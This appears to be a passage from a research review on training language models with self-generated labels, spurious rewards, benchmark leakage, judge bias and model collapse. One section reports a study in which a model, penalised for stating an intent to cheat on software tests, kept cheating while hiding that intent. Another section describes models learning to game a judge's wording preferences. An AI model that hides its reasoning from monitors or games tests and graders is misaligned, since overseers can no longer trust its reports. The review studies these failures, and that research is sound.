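| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 34.3 → 44.8 | 53.6 → 46.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 43.1 → 52.7 | 72.4 → 76.1 |
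| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 46.8 → 53.7 | 55.2 → 65.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 18.5 → 29.9 | 43.5 → collapsed |

Every model improved on AMC, but on MMLU-Pro only the two with the highest starting scores did. Training on MMLU-Pro also took about eight times as many updates, because the 80 passes were through a larger set. TTRL raised the score in 23 of the 30 combinations of model and test, lowered it in 4 and collapsed in 3.

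Rahman and colleagues had less success with voting. They tried it on Qwen and Llama models in mathematics, science and graph puzzles, and only a model that had already received extra training on mathematics improved. Qwen2.5-3B gained on science questions at first, then collapsed after 500 updates as it converged on a single output.

Rewarding the majority answer is riskiest on hard questions. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) found that the share of majority answers that were wrong on three mathematics tests rose sharply with difficulty. This is a problem for developers because they are most likely to lack an answer key for hard questions.

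The best evidence that wrong pseudo-labels cause the collapse is an experiment in Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), *When Self-Belief Misleads*. They trained three Qwen3 models on mathematics in three ways: with true answers, with majority votes, and with majority votes after removing every question whose vote was wrong. Accuracy rose and then fell quickly when all the votes were included, but stayed stable when the wrong ones were removed. In the runs that collapsed, the votes became less accurate before performance dropped sharply, as expected from the calculation above. Removing wrong votes requires an answer key, so it isn't a usable remedy.

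### Why wrong labels can still push the model the right way

If training reinforces whatever the model already prefers on each question, it is puzzling that TTRL works as often as it does. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) argue in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that looking at one question at a time is misleading. Training computes a small update to all the model's weights for each question, then applies the sum of the updates for a whole batch. In their measurements on Qwen3 models, a question's own update accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question, and the updates from the other questions in the batch accounted for the rest.

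A wrong label therefore matters mainly if it pushes the model in the same direction as other wrong labels. If 100 errors of equal size all point the same way, they add up to 100 times the size of one error, but if their directions are unrelated, they largely cancel and add up to only about 10 times (√100). The useful part of the update has a shared direction, perhaps because many mathematics problems call for the same skills. This shared part is small for any two questions, but it dominates once a batch contains more than about 50 questions, and Wilson and colleagues used batches of 256.

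They found that the errors from majority votes had no more in common than the effects of a random reward. The majority answer was wrong for 76 questions in the first batch, but they estimated that the combined update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of those questions.

They also tested the idea by corrupting true labels on purpose. They compared the resulting update with the true one using a cosine, which is 1 when two updates point in the same direction, 0 when they are unrelated and negative when they point in opposing directions. Flipping about 20% of the rewards at random left the cosine at about 1. Flipping the same share by a rule based on response length cut it to 0.29, and flipping 31% cut it to −0.13. So the number of wrong labels mattered much less than whether they had something in common.

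Training also produced real gains. Qwen3-4B-Base started with a wrong majority answer on 66 hard test problems, none of which it had trained on. After 20 updates with voting, its majority answer was correct on 13 of them, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce. Among the problems that started with a correct majority answer, about 4% lost it.

Rewarding the model for matching true labels still worked better than rewarding it for matching its own majority answers. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the accuracy of a single answer rose by 23.7 points with majority labels and 26.2 with true labels. The accuracy of a majority vote over 64 answers rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority labels, but to 84.5% with true labels. Training on majority labels mostly taught the model to give in one try the answer it would already have reached by a vote.

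These runs were short and used only one model. Qwen models also improve with some rewards unrelated to correctness, so part of the gain may not depend on the votes. Errors also accumulated from one update to the next slightly faster than unrelated errors would, which over hundreds of updates could add up to the kind of decline that Wang, Lu and colleagues saw. Wilson and colleagues expect voting to do worst where many questions share an error, as with widespread misconceptions.

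### What decides whether a run improves or collapses

He and colleagues found that accuracy typically rises and then falls, and that the timing depends mainly on the model. Voting works while the answers a model favours tend to be right. When they trained on about 17,000 mathematics problems, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B collapsed within 40 updates and Qwen2.5-1.5B within 200. A model built on a variant of Qwen2.5-1.5B and trained on a stronger model's written reasoning did not collapse during the training run. Larger models did not always last longer, as Qwen3-1.7B-Base stayed stable for longer than Qwen3-4B-Base.

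The settings mostly changed when the model collapsed. With 32 votes per question, Qwen3-1.7B-Base collapsed within 180 updates. With 16 it lasted until about 220, and with 8 it did not collapse during a full pass through the data. Extra votes make the pseudo-label more stable, which speeds up training toward that label whether it is right or wrong. A KL penalty delayed collapse by only about 40 updates. Even with the most stable combination of settings, the model collapsed after about 1,000 updates.

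He and colleagues gave the same model 600 updates on training sets of different sizes. It stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems and collapsed with 512 or more. Small sets may be safer because the model soon gives the same answer in every rollout, so all the advantages become zero and training nearly stops. Consistent with this, the model moved only about half as far from its starting point with 32 problems as with 512. The result therefore may not conflict with the idea that errors cancel across many varied questions.

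Training can be stable even when the answers it rewards are wrong. In another run, He and colleagues picked 32 problems on which the model's most common answer was almost always wrong. After 100 updates, the majority answer was wrong on all 32, but the model's scores on two other sets of competition problems had gone up. The AIME25 run also used a small set, but its accuracy score covered the same 30 questions the model had trained on. A developer who cares about the answers to the training problems would call both runs failures, while one who wants a generally better model might be happy with the 32-problem run.

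### Checking the votes with tools

One remedy is to give more weight to answers that pass an outside check. In Liao and colleagues' method, a second model turns each rollout into a short Python program, runs it and compares the result with the rollout's answer. A rollout that passes counts as several votes, five in their best setting. Suppose six of ten rollouts share a wrong answer, the other four have the right one, and only two rollouts pass, both with the right answer. The right answer then gets 2 + 2 × 5 = 12 votes against 6.

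This beat plain TTRL in all 15 comparisons across five models and three mathematics tests. Most gains were a few percentage points. The largest took Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 15.8% to 20.8% on AIME 2024. On logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, plain TTRL lowered a model's accuracy from 52.1% to 48.6%, while checks with a logic solver raised it to 78.5%.

The checking model judged only 73% to 75% of rollouts correctly, because it sometimes translated them into the wrong Python program. Liao et al. got better results by giving extra votes to rollouts that passed than by discarding the rest, since discarding them would also remove right answers that the checker had misjudged. He et al. expect checks by software such as proof checkers to hold up better than votes as training continues, because a proof checker's reliability doesn't depend on the model.

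### Buying a few true labels

A developer can also obtain true answers for some of the questions. For a date that no program can check, such as the footbridge's, that might mean phoning the archive. Wang, Lu and colleagues used true labels for 20% of the training questions. When they chose those questions at random and used majority votes for the rest, the true labels barely helped. Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 32.2% on six mathematics tests, compared with 32.0% for voting alone and 41.1% with true labels for every question.

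Choosing more carefully which labels to buy raised the average to 37.1%. The method trains two small classifiers on features such as how the votes split and how long the responses are. One predicts whether a pseudo-label is right. The other estimates which doubtful labels would change the update most if corrected, and the developer buys correct labels for those. With Qwen3-8B-Base, the method reached 43.6%, close to the 44.6% reached with a full answer key.

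Some of that gain probably came from discarding questions rather than from buying labels. The method drops doubtful questions that it doesn't buy labels for, whereas the random version trains on every remaining vote. The random version also improved when the researchers removed those votes. A few true labels seem to help little if most of the training signal still comes from unreliable votes.

### Stopping early, or starting with a better model

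Accuracy usually rises before it falls, so stopping at the peak would keep the gain, but the peak is hard to identify during training. Agreement among the rollouts keeps rising in both good and bad runs, so it can't be used to detect the decline. Wang, Wang and colleagues reported scores from the end of training because a developer wouldn't know in advance when the decline would start.

He and colleagues propose a short trial run to see how long a model lasts before it collapses. They say this needs no true labels, but they define collapse as the point where fewer than 1% of the rewards match those from an answer key, so measuring it requires one. A small labelled test set would be enough to watch for a decline and would take far less work than labelling all the training questions, though it might miss errors on subjects it doesn't cover.

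Two other fixes don't need labels during RL. Wang, Wang and colleagues weakened the updates from questions on which the vote was close. With this and some other changes, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct rose from 39.5% to 45.3% on the MMLU-Pro questions, where plain TTRL had lowered it to 10.9%. It still collapsed on AIME25. The method doesn't help when a large majority of the votes agree on a wrong answer.

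Rahman and colleagues instead changed the model before RL began. They trained Llama-3.2-3B on about 52 billion words and word fragments of extra mathematical text, then on 43,500 worked solutions with the reasoning written out. Majority voting then improved the model substantially, but not when the solutions left out the reasoning. The method depended on thousands of solutions whose final answers someone had already checked.

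### What the loop can add

Training with TTRL helped Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solve problems on which its original majority answer had been wrong. He and colleagues compared the trained model's single answers with a vote among 1,024 answers from the original model. The vote was right on 37.3% of problems, and the single answers were right 48.9% of the time. They label the test AIME 2024, but this may be a mistake, because Liao and colleagues give 48.9% as TTRL's score on AMC with the same model. The finding holds whichever test was used.

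The model's only training signal came from its own answers, so the improvement doesn't show that it received new information. Most likely, practice on some problems made it better at using methods it already knew, and these methods carried over to other problems. In mathematics, this can lead to a correct answer the model has never produced before, because the answer follows from rules it has learned.

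Facts such as opening dates don't follow from rules in that way. If a model answers 1934, the correct year, more often than any other, voting can train it to give that answer reliably, which helps its users. But voting will reinforce the mistake if the model usually answers 1931, and practice on other bridges is unlikely to correct it because their dates have no bearing on this one.

None of the six studies shows a model learning a fact it lacked, though none was designed to look for this. The closest test was by Wang, Wang and colleagues, who ran TTRL with five models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. The changes in score ranged from −0.8 to +2.6 points. The largest gain is about five questions, which better reasoning or luckier guesses could explain.

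## When does a higher test score not mean more knowledge?

A model can score higher on a test without knowing more about the world. A gain of five questions on GPQA-Diamond could come from better reasoning or from luck. Even much larger gains can mislead, since researchers have raised a model's score on a well-known mathematics test by more than 20 points using rewards that didn't depend on whether its answers were right. Scores can also rise because the grading favours guessing, a judge prefers a certain style, or the test questions were in the training text.

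### Rewards decided by a coin toss

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model, using GRPO with a series of increasingly useless rewards. They tested it on MATH-500, where it had scored 49.4% before this training.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's majority answer | 27.1 |
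| A majority answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

A reward decided by coin toss carries no information about mathematics, so the model can't have learned any from it. Shao and colleagues think training instead made an existing habit more frequent. Before training, 65% of the model's answers contained Python code. It couldn't run the code, so it wrote the output itself. It got 60.9% of problems right when it wrote code and 28.0% when it didn't. Training on random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%.

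The habit can be switched on without any training. When the researchers made every answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python", accuracy rose from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same opening cut the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. Useless rewards also rarely helped Llama or OLMo, two other families of open models.

Random rewards can favour one habit over another even though they push each word's probability up as often as down. Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far a round of updates can move a word's probability, often to within 20% of its starting value. Once a word has risen past the limit, GRPO ignores further pushes up but still applies pushes down. A word that starts at 85% can never reach the upper limit, which would be 102%. If it falls below 68%, though, GRPO ignores further pushes down. Random rewards therefore tend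 to strengthen whatever the model already does with confidence. When the researchers turned clipping off, scores rose in some runs and fell in others.

Chen, Li and colleagues dispute this in *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025). They derive a limit on the size of the clipping effect and conclude that the effect is too weak to act as a training signal. They also report similar gains in Llama models, which Shao and colleagues mostly did not find. In their account, random rewards do harm by rewarding wrong answers, and a strong model gives fewer wrong answers. That explains why random rewards would harm a strong model less, but it doesn't explain as clearly why the model would gain 21 points.

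Some of the 21 points may appear only because the starting score was measured too low. Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a summary of the paper, notes that critics put the untrained model's accuracy at 64.3% rather than 49.4%. If the scores after training are right, the gain from rewarding correct answers shrinks to 14.2 points and the gain from rewarding by coin toss to 6.5. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, who reviewed several papers of this kind, argue that RL should at least beat what a better prompt achieves without training.

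### Had the test leaked into training?

The MATH problems have been public since 2021, often with solutions, and a model trained on billions of web pages may have read them. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6%, without seeing the whole question. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a set of problems released after the Qwen model, neither model reproduced the rest of any problem word for word.

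Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen, by combining random numbers in 5 or 10 steps. Rewarding correct answers steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B until it beat the original model's best of 16 attempts. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains on 5-step problems, and these mostly disappeared on 10-step ones. Rewarding wrong answers and penalising right ones made the model collapse. They conclude that the gains on MATH-500 came from recalling leaked answers.

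The leak is hard to doubt, but this comparison doesn't prove that it caused the gains. The new problems are also a different kind from those in MATH-500, since long sums don't call for the methods that competition problems do. The reward also differed, giving partial credit for near misses. Shao and colleagues provide a fairer comparison. On AIME 2025, a competition written after the models' training data ended, the rewards other than the one for correct answers changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. On AIME 2024, rewards decided by coin toss had added 10.2 points.

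Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for signs of recall inside the model. They measured perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average −log *p* penalty per word. Lower perplexity means that the model assigns the text a higher probability. As Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on incorrect rewards, its perplexity fell on the answers to MATH-500 but rose on the full text of questions and answers. In Llama and OLMo, both rose. The researchers traced the recall to a few middle layers, and they could raise or lower the score on leaked questions by strengthening or weakening certain neurons there. However, they counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which would include any question it had learned to solve.

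*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports gains on new problems, which leakage can't explain. The experiment used two saved copies of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of the main stage of pre-training and one from slightly later, after training on a curated mixture of text had begun. Both copies were trained on the same rollouts with the same random rewards, in 16 runs each, and then tested on freshly generated arithmetic problems. With rollouts from the earlier copy, the later copy's best run went from 13.5% to 80.0%, while the earlier copy's best run reached only 9.5%.

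These are the best runs. The average gains were much smaller, at 4.5 points for the later copy and 0.6 for the earlier one, so a developer who tried this once would probably gain little. Picking out the run that reached 80% also requires an answer key, which brings back some of the information missing from the random rewards.

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random strings but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem. In the best of 32 runs, the score rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run scored above 23%. The model had no real question to learn from in either case, so it must have become better at using skills it already had.

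In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) regard the cause of these gains as unsettled. The cause may well differ between models. Recall may explain much of Qwen's gain on MATH-500, while OLMo's gain on new problems may come from skill it already had but wasn't using.

The leak also casts some doubt on the voting experiments, many of which used Qwen models and AMC problems. Given 60% of an AMC problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word 42% of the time. But voting also raised a Llama model's AMC score, and Wu and colleagues found no such recall in the Llama model they tested, so the leak probably doesn't fully explain the voting results either.

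### When a guess beats "I don't know"

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". If a model has probability *p* of being right, a guess scores *p* points on average and abstaining scores none, so a model can raise its expected score by guessing instead of abstaining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this scoring is a major reason why false statements survive post-training. Of the ten widely used tests they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit.

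Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 multiple-choice questions with four options. One says "I don't know" to the other 40 and scores 60. The other guesses, gets 10 of the 40 right by luck and scores 70. The second model scores higher but knows no more, and it has made 30 false statements. Kang and colleagues' RL experiment showed that training can produce this behaviour. Their model guessed when abstaining was penalised as heavily as a wrong answer.

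A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs *c* points, a guess earns *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) on average, which is above zero only if

*p* > *c*/(1 + *c*)

If a wrong answer loses 1 point, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. In the example, the guessing model's score falls to 40 and the cautious model's stays at 60. Kalai and colleagues propose that each question should state a confidence threshold *t* and that a wrong answer should lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A threshold of 90% then means a penalty of 9. They list a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but their formula gives 3.

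The threshold works only if the model's confidence matches its accuracy. A model that answers 1931 in five of eight rollouts about the footbridge is about 62% confident, so with a threshold of 75% it should say "I don't know". Training on its own majority answers could raise its confidence above the threshold, although nobody has contacted the archive to check the date. Kalai and colleagues reproduce results showing that the confidence of GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, matched its accuracy well after pre-training and less well after RL.

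Abstaining matters most for facts like the footbridge's date. Kalai and colleagues prove that when facts follow no pattern, a well-calibrated model's error rate on them will be at least roughly the share that appears only once in its training data. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after pre-training. This holds even if every statement in the data is true.

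### Judges that reward style

When no program can check an answer, developers often have another language model grade it. Its grades depend on wording as well as content, and reinforcement learning finds the wording that scores well. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that tended to approve any answer that opened like reasoning. By the end of training, 94% of the model's outputs had become "Thought Process:".

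A judge's mild preference for certain wording is harder for a developer to notice than a strong one. In one study, researchers trained a model on scores from a judge that graded each step of its reasoning. When they rephrased the model's responses, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared. If the rephrasing kept the content, that share of the gain came from the wording.

Judges may also prefer their own outputs, a bias called self-preference. When the same model writes and grades the answers, any preference it has for certain phrasings favors its own, and RL will strengthen those phrasings whether or not the content is right. Adding judges helps less than one might expect because they tend to make the same mistakes. According to Gupta and Joshi, one study found that nine leading models together were equivalent to only about two independent votes.

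A stronger judge doesn't always solve the problem. In one experiment, training with judges that reasoned before grading avoided the obvious failures that simpler judges produced. But the trained model's answers also fooled the more trusted judge used to check the results. The model won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing test. In a medical experiment with a strong judge and a written list of criteria, other judges that didn't use the list preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. The strong judge applied the criteria well enough, but the criteria missed much of what makes an answer good.

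### Test questions in new words

Test questions can also enter training through synthetic data. If a model rewrites a web page that discusses a test problem, it can produce the same problem in new words. A filter that looks for long runs of matching words would miss it. The check that Wu and colleagues used might miss it too, because it tests whether the model can continue the original wording.

When Shao and colleagues changed the numbers in familiar problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate, which recalling stored answers can't explain. But when they retold a problem as a different story, the model stopped writing code. It seems to have learned a method that works beyond the original questions but depends partly on their phrasing. If a developer's synthetic data consisted of reworded test problems, a model trained on it could learn many such methods, and its score would overstate how well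 it handled other kinds of problems.

A developer could directly measure how reworded test questions affect scores by training two copies of a model on the same synthetic text, with those questions removed from one copy's data, and comparing the copies on both the test and new problems.

### A penalty that hid cheating

A measure of honesty can also improve without the model becoming more honest. Models sometimes write in their reasoning that they intend to cheat, for example by making a software test pass without solving the task. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, penalised such reasoning during training. The model learned to hide its intent while still cheating, which would look like success to anyone who only read the reasoning. The researchers advise against applying strong pressure of this kind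 to a model's reasoning.

The result also suggests that if developers penalise false sentences in a model's reasoning to stop it from memorising them, the model might write fewer falsehoods there but still state them in its answers. Developers would need to test the answers separately.

### Some gains are real

Leaked answers, lucky guesses and style don't explain every gain. On the new arithmetic problems, training with correct rewards raised the Qwen model's score above the original model's best-of-16 score, and the answers could not have come from a web page. Unpublished research problems would be a harder test. If a model solved nearly all of 50 long, unpublished physics calculations, leaks from published papers could not explain its score, and lucky guesses would be very unlikely to.

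Tests can also understate what a model can do, because graders and answer keys are sometimes wrong. Gupta and Joshi describe a study which found that 16.4% of a model's answers that had been marked wrong were right. Either the key was incomplete or the grader had failed to recognise an equivalent answer. RL with such a grader would train the model away from some correct answers.

A real gain in arithmetic or physics still need not extend to facts such as the footbridge's date, which don't follow from rules.

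### Telling real gains from apparent ones

A higher score on the training questions is weak evidence of knowledge, because a model can also learn to fit wrong labels. Rahman and colleagues replaced correct labels with the model's most common wrong answers. On mathematics, Llama's training reward rose almost as fast with mostly wrong labels as with correct ones, but its test results got worse once half the labels were wrong.

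Testing on new questions is the simplest remedy for leakage. The questions can come from a recent competition or from a program that generates them, though a competition stops being new once people post its solutions. The 2026 ICML conference version of *Spurious Rewards* also recommends a control run, which trains a copy of the model on useless rewards for comparison. If the useless rewards produce most of the gain, the developer can't credit it to what the real rewards taught. The paper also recommends testing several families of models, which few people do. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used Qwen.

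Comparing results question by question can reveal losses that don't show up in the average. In one study of models that trained on their own judgements, 21.6% of problems went from solved to unsolved and only 0.7% became solvable, while average single-attempt accuracy held steady or rose. The models had become more consistent on the problems they could still solve. Giving partial credit for abstaining, or penalizing errors, would also distinguish a model that knows more from one that guesses more.

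Asking a question several times in different words shows whether a model's right answer is dependable. A model might answer 97% of easy questions correctly on a single try, but only 86% when it must be right five times in a row, with slightly different wording each time.

That drop alone doesn't show gaps in knowledge, because random errors would produce the same figure (0.97⁵ is about 0.86). To tell the two apart, a developer would have to check whether the model keeps missing the same questions.

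None of these checks tests for a particular false belief, and an average over thousands of questions will hardly change if a model picks up a few. Atmakuru and Goyal's multiple-choice questions are a better example to follow, because each one targets a falsehood that the model had produced during training. A developer could ask about the footbridge in several wordings before and after training, with 1931, 1934 and "I don't know" among the options. If the model chose 1931 more often afterwards, training would have strengthened that answer, but the developer would still need the archive's record to know that it was wrong.

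## What is lost when models train on earlier models' text?

A model that trains on another model's text can't learn facts that the text leaves out, and rare facts usually disappear first. When this repeats over successive models, they lose accuracy and variety, which is called model collapse. How bad it gets depends largely on whether developers keep the older text.

### Variety shrinks with each sample

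Suppose someone measures the heights of *n* people and fits a normal distribution, or bell curve, to them. They throw the measurements away, draw *n* new heights from the curve, fit a second curve to those, and repeat. A curve's width depends on its variance, the average squared distance from the mean. A sample always lies a little closer to its own mean than to the mean of the curve it came from, so the fitted variance is slightly too small on average. Each round multiplies the expected variance by 1 − 1/*n*. After 100 rounds, about 37% of the variance is expected to remain if *n* is 100 (0.99¹⁰⁰), and about 99% if *n* is 10,000.

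Statisticians can correct for this by dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n* when they calculate the variance. The expected variance then stays the same, but the curves still narrow. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) proves that the variance still goes to zero with probability 1.

Both statements can be true because an average over many runs can differ from a typical run. If a number goes up by half or down by half with equal chance, its expected value doesn't change, but one rise and one fall leave it at 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 of where it started. With 100 people and the corrected formula, a typical run keeps about 37% of its variance after 100 rounds, while a few runs with very wide curves keep the average from falling. Each curve's mean also drifts, so the curve can end up narrow and centred on the wrong height.

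Increasing the sample size each round can stop the shrinking if the increase is fast enough. In the master's thesis *Context Collapse*, Ott (2025) proves that the bell curve collapses unless the data grow quickly or the earlier data stay in use. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) gives an example in which each estimate has a small bias and the samples have to grow faster than the square of the number of rounds. At that rate, someone who started with 1,000 documents would need more than 100,000 by the tenth round.

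### How a rare fact disappears

Suppose one of 1,000 documents gives the footbridge's true opening year, 1934, and each new document written by a model trained on them has a 1 in 1,000 chance of mentioning that year. If the model writes 1,000 new documents, the chance that none of them mentions 1934 is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. In that case, if the next model trains only on the new documents, no later model in the loop can recover the year.

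A rare fact can be lost in any round, so the chance that it is gone rises to about 73% after five rounds and 84% after ten. A fact that appears in 1 of 100 documents is much safer, since a sample of 1,000 documents would miss it only about once in 23,000 tries.

Whether a statement is true doesn't affect its chance of lasting. Shumailov and colleagues show that if the loop runs long enough, only one possibility remains, and each possibility's chance of being that one equals its original share. If three-quarters of the statements about the footbridge give 1931 and the rest give 1934, the loop has a three-in-four chance of ending with only 1931.

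Real language models don't copy documents like this. They give some probability to sentences that weren't in their training data, so a later model could still produce 1934, but only by chance.

### The experiment that made the term known

In a *Nature* paper, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125M, a small Meta model with 125 million weights, on Wikipedia articles. This lowered its perplexity on other real articles from 115 to 34. They then split the training text into blocks of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block. This produced an artificial dataset as large as the original, on which they trained the next model, and so on for nine generations.

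One set of runs used none of the original text after the first model, and perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. Another set added a random 10% of the original text in every generation, and performance degraded only slightly. The original text probably helped, but the second set also made ten passes through the data instead of five, which may account for some of the difference.

Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the first model wrote a muddled passage about churches, the fifth-generation model listed languages, and the ninth-generation model wrote about jackrabbits with black, white, blue and red tails. Across the dataset, later models wrote more of the text that the original model was likely to produce, but also some that it would almost never have written. The text therefore became less varied and contained new errors. Penalising repetition, an obvious remedy, made the later models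 worse.

The paper distinguishes early collapse, in which a model loses rare content, from late collapse, in which its output barely resembles the original data. The jackrabbit output is closer to late collapse. Early collapse is harder to notice because most of what the model writes still looks normal.

The researchers also generated text with beam search, a method that keeps the few most probable continuations at each step. Beam search favours likely text even more than ordinary sampling does, so it may have sped up the loss of variety.

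### Keeping the old data

Developers have little reason to discard all their human-written text each time they train a model. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained each new model on the original data and every batch of synthetic data produced since. This prevented the collapse they saw when new synthetic data replaced the earlier data. For linear regression, which fits a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions, they proved that the expected error with this method never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times the first model's error.

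The reason is easiest to see when the model is a single average. Suppose the first estimate, from real data, has a sampling error with a variance of 1. If each later model trains only on the previous model's output, every round adds another error with the same variance, so the variance after *t* models is *t*. If each model instead trains on the real data and all earlier outputs, the newest batch is only 1/*t* of the data, so its error shifts the estimate by 1/*t* as much and adds 1/*t*² to the variance. The total variance, 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, never exceeds π²/6.

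| Number of models trained so far | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error variance, data replaced | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 100 |
| Error variance, all data kept | 1 | 1.25 | 1.46 | 1.55 | 1.63 |

Dey and Donoho (2024), in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, extend this result to a wider range of statistical models.

Keeping the data also helps preserve rare facts. The one document that mentions 1934 stays in the collection, so each new model can learn the year from it. There is about a 5% chance that ten rounds of generated text never mention the year, and even then the original document remains. When generated text replaced the data, the chance of losing the year for good within ten rounds was 84%.

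The error in this calculation has a limit, but every model after the first is still slightly worse than the first, even though it trains on more data and costs more to train.

The result also depends on the type of model. The standard way to fit a model is maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the data most probable. *When Models Don't Collapse* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2025) proves that this method can avoid collapse under common assumptions, even as the share of real data approaches zero. It also gives examples where those assumptions fail and collapse happens arbitrarily fast, even though the same method would work well on real data.

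### Incompatible definitions

*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) seems to contradict Gerstgrasser and colleagues. It proves that, for regression models, collapse generally persists in a mixture of real and synthetic data unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. Giving the synthetic data less weight doesn't solve the problem unless the weighting removes almost all the synthetic data. Collapse is worse in larger models when the synthetic data differ a lot from the real data.

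More data doesn't help if the same share of it is biased. For example, if 1% of weight measurements come from a scale that reads 10 kg too high, the average is 0.1 kg too high, and a million more measurements with the same mixture won't change that. Dohmatob and colleagues call this kind of remaining error "collapse", while Gerstgrasser and colleagues use the word for error that keeps growing from model to model. A model whose error settles at a slightly raised level has therefore collapsed by the first definition but not the second.

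Schaeffer and colleagues argue in *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) that researchers use "model collapse" to mean several different things, so the same results can count as collapse for one researcher but not another. They suggest that researchers state which kind of decline they measure. Gerstgrasser and colleagues had already listed four kinds: error that grows without limit, output that narrows to one or a few types, output that becomes uniformly random, and amplified flaws from earlier models.

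Researchers have since added more definitions of collapse. *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs* (Keisha, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes models whose factual accuracy declines while their writing stays fluent. According to *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026), demographic biases grow before standard measures show any decline. To someone asking when the footbridge opened, these definitions matter more than whether the average error has a limit.

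### How much real data is enough?

Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025), in *Lost in Retraining*, which *Physical Review Letters* published in May 2026, reach a surprising result: one real data point can be enough to prevent collapse. They study exponential families, simple statistical models that a fixed list of averages fully determines. Their examples are

- the Ising model, which can be pictured as a set of switches that are each up or down;
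- the Poisson distribution, which describes counts, such as the number of letters that arrive in a day;
- a model with a separate parameter for every possible outcome.

Such a model collapses if it trains by maximum likelihood only on its own samples. For example, if the switches are independent and 60% of them start in the up position, the model has a 60% chance of ending with all of them up and a 40% chance of ending with all of them down.

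Adding one new real data point from outside the loop in every round prevents collapse in the examples with independent switches and with counts, even if the number of synthetic points grows without limit. King's College London's press release *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026) says that one point prevents collapse "in all cases", but the paper says that the effect depends on the model and on where the outside data come from.

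Avoiding collapse also doesn't make the model accurate. Suppose the true average count is 10 and one real count arrives in each round. By the paper's formula for this case, the model's estimate keeps varying around 10 with a standard deviation of √(10/2), or about 2.2. This makes it as accurate as the average of two real counts, however many synthetic counts the model trains on. With 100 real counts per round, it would be as accurate as the average of 200.

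Adding one real document per round would also recover a lost fact slowly. If 1 in 1,000 human-written documents gives the footbridge's year, the year would take 1,000 rounds on average to reappear. Jangjoo and colleagues caution that large neural networks have far more parameters than the classical statistics in their paper assumes.

Wang, Niu and Li (2026), in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, cover a much wider range of models but assume a larger supply of real data. In every round, a fixed number of new real documents and a fixed number of synthetic ones join everything collected so far. Let α be the real share of each new batch, and suppose that a model trained on *n* real documents has an error of at most a constant times *n*^(−*p*). After *t* rounds, leaving aside a logarithmic factor when *p* = α, the error is then at most a constant times

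*t*^(−min(*p*, α))

The model therefore converges to the distribution of the real data, but convergence can be very slow if the share of real data is small. If *p* is 0.5 and 60% of each batch is real, the bound halves when the number of rounds quadruples. If only 10% is real, the number of rounds must increase about 1,000-fold to halve the bound. The formula gives an upper limit, so actual convergence may be faster.

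This doesn't conflict with *Strong Model Collapse*, where the synthetic data have the same flaws however much data there is. In Wang, Niu and Li's loop, each model writes the next batch, so the synthetic text improves as the models improve.

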